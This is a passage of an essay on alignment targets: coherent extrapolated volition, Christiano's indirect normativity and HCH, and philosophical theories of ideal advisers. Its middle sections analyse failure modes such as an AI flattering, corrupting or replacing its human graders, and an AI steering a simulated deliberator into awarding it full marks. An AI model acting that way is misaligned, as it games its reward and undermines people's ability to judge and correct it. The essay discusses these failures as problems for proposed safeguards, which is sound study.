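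Yudkowsky's AI would do something like this for all of humanity. It would use models of people's minds, and everything else it knows, to estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that enough of them would share.

The kind of person someone wishes they were can overrule what they decide. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he just hates Steve, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

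Fred's box is easy and the trillion digital minds are not, so the AI also has to keep track of three ways in which an answer can be doubtful:

- **Spread:** the AI can't predict what the citizen would want, perhaps because it depends on whom she happens to talk to.
- **Muddle:** she would complain if her society created the minds, and also if it didn't.
- **Distance:** the answer is hard to explain to her as she is now. At short distance she would agree as soon as she heard it, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

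The AI weighs how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a mild, muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than making it happen. If the citizen's distant, much wiser self would be horrified by the digital minds, that is a good reason to hold off, even if the citizen can't understand why, but the AI should require much more evidence before acting on that self's delight. When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

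Yudkowsky had second thoughts about some of these rules before he finished the paper, because they could make the original design too hard to replace. He meant the design as a starting point that could be rewritten according to humanity's volition, for example to serve each person's own volition separately. He started with a collective process because he thought it could turn itself into an individual one, but not the other way round.

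A majority could also turn out to be cruel. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of people still don't care about fairness after all the improvements. They might agree to let anyone do anything with their own computers, including creating and torturing innocent minds. He accepts that this could happen but refuses to add a rule against it, because he thinks programmers who fixed the answers in advance would be taking over the world.

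His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only say yes or no. This is hard because a good future may still look horrifying. Many Americans in 1800 would have vetoed the America of 2000. After a veto, the programmers could change the method and try again, but he would allow them only about three attempts, because someone who picks the best of three outcomes already has about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

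The AI wouldn't have to predict any one person perfectly. It might be 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something, while being unsure whether the citizen would. This works if its mistakes about different people mostly cancel out, which they won't if it makes the same mistake about everyone. That happened with the digital twins, nearly all of which accepted the risky vaccine. Adding more twins would have made that estimate more precise but not more accurate.

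Yudkowsky didn't want the models to be conscious. He worried that this restriction could bias the results, particularly about which simulations are conscious. The society would need to know this before it created a trillion digital minds.

Bostrom's book considers two alternatives. In the first, the AI does what is morally right, if there is a truth about that. If the bliss faction is correct, the AI might then turn everyone into something more blissful, including people who would rather stay as they are. In the second, the AI finds out which actions are morally permissible and chooses the one that humanity's extrapolated volition prefers. This might let the citizen keep her planet, if keeping it is morally permissible.

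Few people treat any of this as a plan for the first superintelligence. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that coherent extrapolated volition "may be very difficult to implement" and looked for easier substitutes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can give it a complicated goal.

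### A deliberation that never has to happen

Yudkowsky described the step that turns a mind into a volition as "something complicated". In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define it exactly. He thought his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, though he didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

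As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, the proposal first defines one human brain mathematically, then defines an imaginary environment where that brain can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The person there has a computer of almost unlimited power, which she could use to run experiments or make copies of herself. When she is ready, she writes down a utility function, a rule that gives every possible future a score. The AI's goal is to get the highest score it can.

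Nobody has to run any of this, because the two definitions already determine what she would write, just as the expression 7¹⁰⁰⁰ determines a number with 846 digits. Finding that number's last digit doesn't require multiplying it out. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and 1,000 is a multiple of 4, so the last digit is 1. The AI would look for similar shortcuts, such as reading what the citizen has written, talking to her, or working out which arguments she would eventually find convincing.

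A person's conclusion after centuries of thought probably has no shortcut as neat as that one, so the AI would be uncertain. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the citizen would end up in favour of the trillion minds, and expects her to score its options like this:

| | If she would be in favour | If she would be against | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the minds now | 0.2 | −1 | −0.04 |
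| Wait | 0.18 | 0 | 0.144 |

Waiting does little harm if she would be in favour, so the AI should wait even though it thinks she would probably approve. With these scores, it should go ahead only if it is more than 98% sure she would approve. The proposal's most attractive feature is that an AI that accounts for its uncertainty about her values has a reason to keep options open and ask the real citizen what she thinks.

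This caution depends on the AI's probabilities being reasonable. An AI that is wrongly 99% sure will create the minds. It may correct its estimate as it gets smarter, but it can't undo what it has already done. The AI also has a reason to acquire more computing power to estimate her answer better. Someone who discussed the proposal with Christiano worried that the AI might use up the universe to improve its estimate.

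Defining the person is also difficult. One of Christiano's early ideas was to record how someone responds to many inputs, then take the simplest model that fits the records. But Christiano (2011) had already pointed out, in *Hazards for formal specifications*, that if the laws of physics are simple, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may simulate the entire universe. That program fits the records but doesn't pick out the person, so it can't be used to put her in an imaginary room. If some other being is simulating her, the shortest program might describe that being instead, and the being could end up writing the utility function.

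Christiano later thought the recordings were unnecessary. He also worried less than some critics about small errors in a model of a brain, because a slightly broken model makes bad predictions and people can reject it. People can catch errors this way if they show up quickly, but not the small errors in learning that can also affect emulations.

Even a perfectly defined person could fail inside the imaginary room, and nobody outside would notice because the room doesn't exist. She might not be clever enough to use the computer well, and nobody knows how clever she would need to be. She might also build an AI to help her and lose control of it, and that AI would then write the utility function.

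She might also decide to simulate the real AI and ask for its advice. If the real AI expects her to do this and take the advice, it has a reason to be the sort of AI that would advise her to give every future full marks, since that would raise its score. Supporters answered that the room should have no inputs, so that the AI can't reach her unless she chooses to simulate it. She could put that off until she understood how to do it safely, but the plan then depends on her waiting long enough.

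One critic compared this approach to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon where people would work on global warming. The comparison is a little unfair, because an AI can make estimates about the room without building it, but it still raises the question of why the person in the room should be imaginary rather than real.

### Real people who grade the AI

Christiano later preferred real deliberation. In this version, the AI keeps people safe and lets them deliberate however they like, while it collects resources and keeps options open for them. After a very long time, they review everything the AI has seen and done and score its behaviour from −1 to 1, where 0 means nothing morally relevant happened. The AI tries to earn a high score.

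People no longer have to define a brain or an imaginary room, but they have to live alongside the AI they will grade. The easiest way for the AI to get a perfect grade might be to change the graders. It could flatter them for decades, or replace them with robots that would grade it highly.

To prevent this, Christiano suggested asking people at short intervals, perhaps every hour, whether they are happy with who they have become. Each person says how much of what they value was lost when their earlier self turned into their present self. An ordinary hour loses almost nothing, while an hour in which a robot replaces someone loses everything. The AI's goal is then to maximise

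final score × share kept in hour 1 × share kept in hour 2 × … × share kept in the last hour

He multiplied the shares because an average would hide a disaster. If the AI replaced the citizen with a robot for one hour of a year and treated her perfectly for the other 8,759, her average would be 99.99%, but the product would be 0.

For this version he also dropped negative scores and let the final score run from 0 to 100%. He did this for simplicity, but it matters because, with negative scores, an AI that expected to score −1 could raise its score to 0 by corrupting the graders.

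Multiplying together the fractions of value kept each hour turns tiny hourly losses into large ones over long periods. If people lose 0.001% of what they value each hour, they keep 92% after a year but only about 0.02% after a century. To keep 90% over MacAskill's 10,000 years, they could lose only about a billionth per hour, and nobody can judge their own losses that precisely. Christiano thought this way of combining the numbers had many problems, but he expected something similar to work.

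Whoever gives the hourly scores also has to understand the AI's actions as well as the AI itself does. If the AI influences the citizen in a way she can't detect, she will report that she is fine. So the plan needs a way to check a superintelligent AI's work, though only to determine whether the AI has tampered with anyone.

Little of this exists yet. A researcher at ARC, the research group Christiano founded, favours a similar arrangement, in which an AI follows the user's current preferences in everyday matters and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The researcher considers deciding what to align AI to the most neglected part of the group's agenda, and expects to wait years before testing methods for it. One of the main technical difficulties is rewarding an AI for making the world good without also rewarding it for making the user *think* the world is good.

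### Copies who ask copies

Christiano's other well-known idea replaces one long deliberation with many short ones. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh and a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could also use the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

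Suppose the citizen uses such a machine to decide whether to support the trillion digital minds. Each person has an hour to think.

1. The citizen splits her question into three. How likely is each mind to be miserable? How many times worse is a miserable life than a happy life is good? Would it be wrong to make the minds even if they were happy?
2. Three copies of her take one question each, and each splits it into two.
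3. Six more copies get questions small enough to answer directly.

The copy with the third question asks whether farmers wrong a child by having it partly to help on the farm. She also asks whether it matters that designers choose what the digital minds enjoy. One copy answers that the farmers do nothing wrong if the child can leave when it grows up. Another answers that the designers' choice matters a lot, because a designer could make a mind content with anything. The copy who asked combines the two answers and reports that making the minds would be wrong unless they can quit.

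The other two copies report that each mind has a 10% chance of being miserable, and that a miserable life is five times as bad as a happy one is good. The citizen calculates that each mind would add, on average, 0.4 times the value of a happy life (0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4). She decides to support the plan if the minds can quit.

This takes 3 + 6 = 9 copies. Together with the citizen they do ten hours of thinking, and if the copies at each level work at the same time, she has her answer in three hours. In general, if everyone asks *q* questions and there are *L* levels, the number of people, including the original, is

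1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*L* − 1)

A commenter asked what would happen if each person had one day and could put questions to ten others, across ten levels. That comes to 1,111,111,111 people and about 3 million years of work. paulfchristiano guessed that they could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass along references to material without copying it out, but said most people weren't so optimistic. The commenter doubted it too, since one day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

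Those 3 million years of work could take only ten days if everyone can ask all ten questions at once. If each question depends on the answer to the one before, the work has to happen one day at a time, and takes 3 million years. (Debate between AIs is a more efficient way to use a similar tree of questions, as Beth Barnes explained to AXRP (2021).)

The copies could also fail to produce an answer. If the citizen passes her question on unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody works on it. They can avoid this by asking only smaller questions than the ones they received. If they ask each other in circles, more than one set of answers may fit the definition. For example, every copy might return a message so persuasive that whoever reads it repeats it word for word. This fits the definition because each copy says exactly what she would say after hearing from the others. paulfchristiano agreed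 that someone would have to rule out such cases rather than just hope the method avoids them.

Simulated people can also make ordinary mistakes. If each of the 1.1 billion people has a 1% chance of making one, there will be about 11 million mistakes, and the people higher up have to catch the important ones. Asking three copies the same question and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because perfect copies give identical answers to identical questions.

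Nobody could run the full tree, so paulfchristiano also defined versions for real AI. In one, an AI predicts what a person would say after consulting that same AI. This system can't be more capable than the predicting AI, and he didn't know whether it would be as capable. If the person refuses to rely on answers she doesn't understand, the system is more likely to reflect her judgement, but it can do less.

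### Can people split up a hard question?

The citizen's nine copies missed a connection between two of their answers. The copy who estimated a 10% chance of misery didn't know that another copy was about to recommend a right to quit. If the minds can quit, the unhappy ones will leave or ask for changes, so the chance of misery may be much lower. The citizen can notice this and ask again, but in a tree of a billion people, many such connections would be between the answers of copies who never hear of each other.

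Other questions may be impossible to split among copies. Someone who lives among digital minds for ten years might slowly stop seeing them as tools. 88,000 copies who each spent an hour with them and then wrote a note seem unlikely to arrive at the same view. Perhaps the best note would persuade a reader in an hour, in which case the ten years were a slow way of finding it. But if the change comes from getting used to digital minds rather than from an argument, the copies would have nothing to write down that could produce it.

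There is little evidence on how well hard problems can be split into easier ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a way to train AI on problems too complicated for a person to judge. An expert splits a problem into easier ones, a weak AI solves those, and the expert combines the results. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder problem. The method worked on algorithmic problems, but there is a known way to split those, and people disagree about whether there is one for ethics.

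More recent results bear on this question only indirectly. Cooper and colleagues, for example, had trouble splitting up the rating of a single objection. The agents in the simulated poll about nuclear reactors usually gave in to an opposing argument when told that it was their own. This habit would be disastrous in an AI that played the copies, because every answer a person reads in a tree of copies really is her own.

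No experiment seems to have compared a tree like this with one person who thought about the same question of value for months. Volunteers could do this without emulations or even AI. Some could play the copies for an hour each, while others spent a summer on the whole question. Both groups could then read each other's answers and say whether they had missed anything.

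## Would a copy's conclusions speak for the person?

From here on, we assume that the copying works perfectly. The citizen's copy starts with all of her memories, values and habits of thought. The copy took on the job willingly and lives well, and nobody tampers with her. She spends a thousand subjective years considering whether society should create the trillion digital minds, and concludes that it should. The citizen, less than three days older, still thinks it would be monstrous. Should she change her vote because her copy reached a different conclusion?

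### Sleeping on it

People often let their later judgements overrule their earlier ones. Someone who writes a furious letter at night and throws it away in the morning still regards the decision as her own, because she has the same values and has had longer to think. A copy also starts with the person's values and has much longer to think. If one night can improve a person's judgement, it would be odd to dismiss the conclusions her copy reaches after a thousand years.

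But in the morning no evening self is left who wants to post the letter, whereas the citizen still holds her old view, has reasons for it, and will have to live with the result of the vote. The change of mind happened to somebody else. It is more as if an identical twin had left home at forty, come back very wise, and told her how to vote. She should listen to the twin, but most people wouldn't think she had to obey.

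Unlike a twin, however, the copy had the citizen's memories, so its report shows her one place where her own views can lead. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how much that should matter.

### Advice from a better self

A forum post that crazy88 co-wrote in 2013 traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the view that a person's good is whatever he would want now if he could foresee all the consequences of his choices. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed an "ideal observer", an impartial and fully informed being whose approval would settle what is right for everyone. Later theories replaced this observer with a better version of the person herself. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she knew everything about herself and her situation and reasoned without mistakes. David Lewis proposed in *Dispositional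 theories of value* (1989) that a value is roughly something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*.

The better self has to be an adviser, because she would often be a bad example to follow. A woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't bother, because she already knows. Overton (1996), reviewing a paper by Smith, distinguishes what a person's rational self would tell someone in her position to do from what that self would do. After a thousand years, the copy may want only to go on talking to her friends in the simulation, so the citizen needs to know what the copy wants for *her*.

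The adviser in these theories is imaginary and fully informed by definition, whereas the copy is a real person who has read a lot. *Good advice and rational action* objects to *The Moral Problem* on the grounds that people cannot find out what their fully rational selves would say, so they can only take advice from others. The citizen could talk to her copy, but it would still make mistakes.

A few of those mistakes are tolerable if the copy's verdict is only evidence of what is good for the citizen, but the verdict has to be exactly right in every case if it is what *makes* something good for them. crazy88's post uses this distinction to defend Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a way to estimate people's values without defining them.

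### Why should knowing more count?

David Enoch, who defends moral deference, asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks values come from desires should consult a better-informed self. A person who wants to know the time has a reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever her watch showed, a dying battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if there is a moral truth about the digital minds, more thought might help the copy find it. But if the right answer for the citizen depends only on what she wants, it isn't clear why her present desires shouldn't settle it.

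The best reply is Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). A woman who longs to marry her school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Sobel compares the better-informed self to someone in a careful test of ice cream. The testers might vary the order of the flavours and have her clean her palate between them, so that she learns what each one is really like. They can design the test without knowing which flavour she will prefer. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

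Sobel's reply works well for part of the copy's job. If the citizen pictures the digital minds as weary servants, and the copy has lived next door to some and found them delighted, the citizen is voting against something nobody has proposed. But the copy could learn what these minds are like in a few years. She would spend most of her thousand years on other questions, such as how much happiness should count against freedom once she knows all about both.

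In 2021 Joe Carlsmith made much the same point about ideal advisers in general. He argued that people mostly want a wiser self to settle conflicts among their values, which is harder than correcting factual mistakes. If facts alone can't tell a person what to want, then knowing all the facts won't settle those conflicts.

### Lives that nobody can compare

An adviser may not be able to learn what every option is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach "unworkable". He argues that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave her unable to experience another properly. For example, an adviser can't find out what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because after one, the rest are no longer first kisses.

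A copy could live each possible life in turn, forget it, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life among thousands of others is not much like living it, and the process might drive the copy mad. Even if it didn't, the copy might see an ordinary life the way people see life after a severe brain injury, and tell the person it was copied from that they would be better off dead.

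Copies seem to offer a way around this, because each copy could live a different life. In a post, crazy88 suggests a similar arrangement, based on an idea of Bostrom's, in which simulated versions of one person vote and trade in a parliament. This avoids the forgetting and remembering, though crazy88 admits that it may not deal with the contempt for ordinary lives. It also means that no copy has lived more than one of the lives. A copy who has raised digital children for centuries and a copy who has spent the same centuries in a monastery can describe their lives to each other, but neither knows what the other's life was like.

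*Against utilitarianism*, a survey by the blogger gwern, collects several other replies. Stephen Campbell would compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, since people's ordinary judgements are rough too. Anton Tupa thinks that knowing the facts about a life may be enough to judge it, without taking on the outlook of the person who lives it. Gwern suggests dropping the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake.

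Together these replies seem good enough for the citizen, who wants help with one vote and doesn't need a perfect ranking of all possible lives. Sobel's argument is a serious problem for the claim that an adviser's verdict defines a person's good, but a much smaller problem for relying on a copy's report of what she found.

Don Loeb raised a more practical difficulty in 1995. It might take lifetimes to learn enough, and a person's judgement could change every time she learned something new. The copy might have opposed the digital minds in year 400, supported them in year 1,000, and opposed them again in year 1,700. gwern replies in his survey that these are human limits, which a powerful enough mind wouldn't have. That reply doesn't help the citizen, because her copy has those same limits.

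It would help if reflection had a natural end, but the essay *thinking (ever better) will continue* argues that it probably doesn't, and that history is unlikely to divide into a period when people solve ethics and a later one when they enjoy the results. If so, the copy's view in year 1,000 is only the view she happened to hold when somebody told her to stop.

### Is she still the same person?

Connie Rosati objected, also in 1995, that the adviser may no longer care about what the person cares about. Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who keeps telling her friends what is wrong with them. To understand how much this hurts, her adviser needs empathy that she lacks. The adviser will then want her to be kinder, but she may have no more reason to listen than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants it. Rosati also doubted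 that one mind could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity, because such a mind would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own with which to choose between them.

As a modest remedy, Norlin suggests giving the adviser only the information that the person herself could take in. A copy in her first few years meets that condition, since she has the citizen's own mind and knows only what the citizen could have learned. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), defends a fully informed adviser. He argues that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the adviser would take them into account, and that the changes full information brings are beneficial. The changes may often be beneficial, but the copy is badly placed to confirm it because she judges them by the values they gave her. A brainwashed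 copy might be just as pleased with the result.

The citizen's own attitude to her values matters too. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach was a taste, so he was willing to eat it if he ever came to like it. He held his opposition to cruelty as an ideal, and wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want to be.

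A citizen shouldn't change her views merely because her copy has changed its own. She would need to hear the copy's reasons. For example, if she hates opera, the copy's new love of twelve-hour operas gives her no reason to attend one. The copy might also learn to accept contented servitude. If the citizen's opposition to servitude is an ideal, she already thinks that getting used to it wouldn't make it right. The copy's conclusions should carry the most weight on questions where she has no settled view and sees herself as still trying to find out.

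This protects her from being talked out of her values, but it would equally have protected Aristotle from being talked out of his defence of slavery. Someone who treats every conviction as an ideal can't learn anything from a copy.

Derek Parfit thought that being the same person matters less than people suppose. If he was right, the claim that a copy is the citizen gives her less reason to listen to it than it might seem. A hundred copies can't all be her, because they are different people from one another, but each can remember her childhood, share her character and want to finish what she started. Parfit thought that connections like these are what matters, and they come in degrees.

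On her first morning, a copy has about as many of these connections to the citizen as the citizen will have to herself the next day. After a thousand years, the forty years they share are less than 4% of the copy's life, and she may remember very little of them. The chain is still unbroken because she always remembered the year before, but an unbroken chain could also link the citizen to a mind with none of the citizen's memories or values.

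The best answer is that a copy speaks for the citizen if she began with the citizen's values and changed them only for good reasons, each of which made sense to her at the time. Her authority then depends on both her closeness to the citizen and her thinking. If it came from closeness alone, she would have the most authority at the start, before she had thought about anything. If it came only from a thousand years of thought, anyone who had thought as long and as well would have the same authority, and there would be no need to copy the citizen. This answer still requires someone to judge which reasons were good.

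### Who decides what counts as good reflection?

Carlsmith had leaned towards an ideal-adviser theory but came to think that this question has no satisfactory answer. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirrors. It can't explain why this is good, and says the closest short answer to whether the patterns are conscious is no. It also tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He knows he would agree if he went through the process that produced this being. But he might also become an egoist after reading a sufficiently persuasive novel, or decide that bliss is the highest good after spending time in a machine that produced it. His agreement afterwards wouldn't show whether he had learned something or something had gone wrong with him.

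The copy's conclusion is ambiguous in the same way, because she is a digital mind herself. After a thousand years as one, she wants society to make a trillion more. She may have learned from experience that such a life is well worth living, or she may have grown partial to her own kind. Even someone who knew every cause of her change of view might not be able to tell which.

A rule for good reflection could come from three places, and Carlsmith finds problems with each:

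- **The facts.** They don't determine whether a person decides better when she is calm or when she is moved.
- **The person's present preferences.** She may be as undecided about how to reflect as about what to value. And if someone prefers to fix his prejudices in place before he starts, nobody could say that he was reflecting badly.
- **What she would prefer after good reflection.** This goes round in a circle, like asking a group to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Almost any process can pass the test of approving itself.

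He also can't see where to set the limits. If someone proposes that ten copies should think for a thousand years and check one another's steps, we can reasonably ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, since any limit could leave a mistake that a longer process would have caught.

Carlsmith's best reply is to accept some vagueness. The word "bald" has no exact cutoff, but some men are clearly bald. Carlsmith is confident that hardly any plausible version of his wiser self would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for him to do so. A commenter on gwern's survey similarly suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, perhaps neither life is better for her. Accepting vagueness saves much of the ideal-adviser view, but it works only where almost every reasonable process gives the same answer.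 People want a long reflection for the questions where that may not happen.

These problems are practical ones for the copy, because someone has to set up her thousand years. Lukas Gloor, who described the retreat with a superintelligent adviser, has listed some of the choices. If she spends the time alone, loneliness may affect what she believes. If she has company, she may come to share her friends' values because she likes them. The order in which she meets the arguments matters if she grows attached to the first theory that fits everything she knows so far. In most human debate, people also compete for status. Without that competition, the copy might think more honestly, or adopt a view so extreme that nobody could live by it.

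The copy will also never be in a hurry. People often discover how much they care about something when someone needs their help at once. At 130,000 times human speed, an emergency that lasts ten minutes outside lasts two and a half years for the copy. Without urgency, she may be less distracted, but she may also lose one of the main things that keep people's ethics focused on other people.

Gloor points out that these are all value judgements, and that the citizen has to make them before the reflection starts. If she is competent to do that, she may also be competent to form some of her moral convictions now. He thinks people with less settled views have more to gain from open-ended reflection. The citizen has little to lose if she has no idea whether creating happy people is good, but if she is certain that nobody should manufacture servants, she could lose a conviction she thinks worth fighting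 for because a process she didn't fully understand happened to reach a different conclusion.

Carlsmith's last objection is that people can use the search for an ideal self to avoid making a choice. After her thousand years, the copy can't ask what she would value after a long reflection, because she has just finished one, so she has to decide. Carlsmith argues that people have to make such choices at every stage, and that they partly create their values by making them. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be a monster, Carlsmith replied that this would be one more fact about the friend, who could still reject the monster and the process that produced it.

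Copies can still be useful under this view, which Carlsmith compares to existentialism. A citizen who refuses to listen to hers is still making a choice, but with less information. No copy can make the decision for her unless she lets it. Carlsmith would be happy to consult any number of imaginary advisers, but trusts them less as they become harder to understand.

### Sixty copies against forty

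Now suppose the citizen has a hundred perfect copies. Each spends a thousand years, without contact with the others, thinking about whether society should create the trillion minds. At the end, 60 think it should and 40 think it shouldn't. Unlike different people, who can start from different values, these copies all started from the same ones, so their disagreement comes entirely from what happened to them afterwards.

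According to Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem*, people have reasons to act only if everyone who was fully rational would end up with the same basic desires. If the copies count as fully rational, the split would mean that the citizen has no reason to vote either way. Sobel (1999) argues that this requirement is too strong. Someone who likes chocolate has a reason to choose it even if an equally rational person prefers vanilla. That explains how each copy could have her own reasons, but not which copy the citizen should follow. Smith has since given up his original argument, which he says "leads to a dead end" (*Rethinking The Moral Problem*, 2024), though he still defends a similar theory of value on other grounds.

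The citizen therefore needs some rule for what to do with the reports. Each of the four below gives the final say to someone different:

| Rule | What happens after a 60–40 split | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | She votes for the minds | The copies as a group |
| Act only if all the copies agree | She votes against | Any single copy who objects |
| Treat the reports as advice | She reads them and makes up her mind | The citizen as she is after reading them |
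| Run the copies briefly and have them report at each step | She may never reach this split | The citizen at every stage |

**Following the majority** makes most sense if there is a moral truth and the copies are separate attempts to find it. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of finding it, their mistakes are independent, and the citizen starts with no idea of the answer. The 60–40 split is then (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely if the majority is right as if it is wrong. She could be more than 99.9% sure that society should create the minds. But if each copy has only a 51% chance of being right, the same split makes her 69% sure. A blind spot that all the copies inherited from her would make the split even weaker evidence.

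If there is no such truth, the count measures how often her copies reach each conclusion under conditions that somebody chose. Majority rule would then give whoever chose those conditions a lot of power over her vote. For example, suppose 50 of the 100 copies heard the case for happiness first, and 45 of them ended up in favour. The other 50 heard the case against servitude first, and only 15 of them ended up in favour, which makes 60 in total. If the organisers had given the first order to only 20 copies and the second to 80, about 18 + 24 = 42 would have been in favour, and the citizen would have had to vote the other way.

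A person could agree in advance to accept whatever her copies conclude, as people agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The copies would then have authority because she gave it to them. Before agreeing, she would be wise to find out what the copies will be given to read.

Requiring unanimity gives each copy the citizen's own power to refuse consent. That is a sensible precaution when nobody can undo the result, but it makes the answer depend on how many copies the citizen makes. If each copy independently has a 99% chance of approving, ten copies will all approve about 90% of the time, a hundred will do so about 37% of the time, and a thousand will almost never do so. Anyone who wanted to block the plan could ask for more copies in the name of caution.

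The rule also needs a safe default, which here is to create nothing. If the minds already existed and the copies disagreed about whether to switch them off, requiring unanimity would keep them running, however miserable they were. Requiring only 95 of 100 copies to agree helps with the first problem but doesn't remove the need for a safe default.

If the citizen treats the reports as advice, she can ask why the copies disagree. If the 60 copies had lived among digital minds and the 40 had only read about them, she might give the 40 less weight. If the order of the arguments explains most of the split, she could listen to one copy from each side debate. A copy is better placed than a superintelligent AI to explain herself, because she remembers holding the citizen's opinions and may remember what first made her doubt them.

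A copy may still fail to get her point across. She might report that it took her three hundred years to see that what the citizen calls freedom is really nine different things, and that she can't explain them in an afternoon. Under this rule, an insight the citizen can't follow has influence only to the extent that she is willing to take it on trust, so she might ignore the best thing any of the copies discovered.

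*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that someone's feelings about a life count towards how good it is for her only if she has them while living it. How she would have felt about it if she had never lived it is irrelevant. The copies can predict how the citizen would feel in a galaxy full of digital minds, but she needn't defer to their own feelings about her life there, because those don't settle how good it would be for her.

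Of the first three rules, advice seems best, because it is the only one under which the quality of the copies' reasons can matter. It can also keep the useful part of the unanimity rule. If 40 copies of the citizen have spent a thousand years on the question and still think the plan would be a terrible mistake, she has good reason to wait before supporting something that nobody can undo.

**Reporting at each step** is the option most like sleeping on a decision. The copies think for one subjective year and report to the citizen. She accepts whatever convinces her, and the next copies start from her updated mind. Her values change only when she changes them, so she never has to ask whether a copy that has become very different from her still speaks for her. A commenter on Carlsmith's argument proposed something similar, in which each slightly improved version approves the next, but expected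 it to fix the most obvious problems quickly and then run into the hard questions.

As with Christiano's hourly scores, small changes can still add up. The citizen could keep a copy from the first day paused, wake her occasionally, and ask what she thinks of the latest conclusions. This would catch some bad changes, though the first-day copy might be just as shocked by real progress. The rule also blocks any discovery that looks worse before it looks better. If a copy has to give up her belief in equality for fifty years before she finds a much better defence of it, the citizen will reject the first report and never hear that defence.

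This rule also removes most of the speed that made copies attractive. At 130,000 times human speed, a copy does a year of thinking in about four minutes, but the citizen might need a week to read the report and decide what she thinks. If the copy reported after each year of a thousand years of thought, she would need 19 years to review the reports. If the vote is in four weeks, she has time for only four reports, each covering 250 years. She would then be back to trusting a copy who had changed for centuries between reports.

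## Would people act on the answers, or should AI decide?

Suppose the citizen reads her copies' reports, argues with the AI for a month, and becomes convinced that creating the trillion digital minds would be a terrible mistake. She still has only one vote. Everyone else could get the same advice, and the society's choice depends on how many of them listen.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has argued that civilisation should survive and keep its options open even if nobody yet knows whether the future will be good. People in the future "will have much more time to study" the question, so it makes sense to let them decide. The benefit of being able to decide later is called option value.

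Jacy Reese Anthis replied in 2018 that this argument assumes its own conclusion. A civilisation that survives can do terrible things as well as good ones. Leaving the decision to later generations helps only if they do the research, use it to decide well, and can carry out their decision. Anyone who expects all of that is already optimistic about the future. Keeping options open is good advice for altruistic people planning their careers because they tend to use their freedom well, but it is much less clear that a whole civilisation would.

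Cheap AI labour takes care of the research, but it can't make anyone use the results. For the AI's answer about the digital minds to change what happens, people have to:

1. ask the question
2. believe the answer
3. care enough to act on it
4. carry out the decision

If each step is 70% likely and independent of the others, all four happen about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If research becomes so easy that somebody is certain to ask, the chance rises only to 34% (0.7³). The steps probably aren't independent, since people who care about ethics are more likely to ask. But even if every society that managed one step managed all of them, the chance would be only 70%.

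Whether 24% is good enough depends on what happens in the other 76% of cases. Suppose a future in which people act on good answers is worth 100, and extinction is worth 0. Survival then has positive expected value unless the other futures average worse than about −32, because 0.24 × 100 ≈ 0.76 × 32. Anthis thought many of them could be very bad, since powerful beings have so often used weaker ones for labour, sport and experiments, and put the expected value of the far future close to zero. Anthis admits that this estimate rests mostly on intuition, but the objection to the option-value argument is sound without it.

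### Why good advice might change nothing

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But in their Forethought essay, they doubt that most people would act on the results.

Some people would accept only reflection that does not question certain beliefs. An environmentalist might ask the AI how best to protect forests but never ask whether forests matter as much as she thinks. Politicians already choose advisers to help carry out their worldview, not to criticize it. Others would see no reason to follow their wiser selves. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead; most people would still buy the present.

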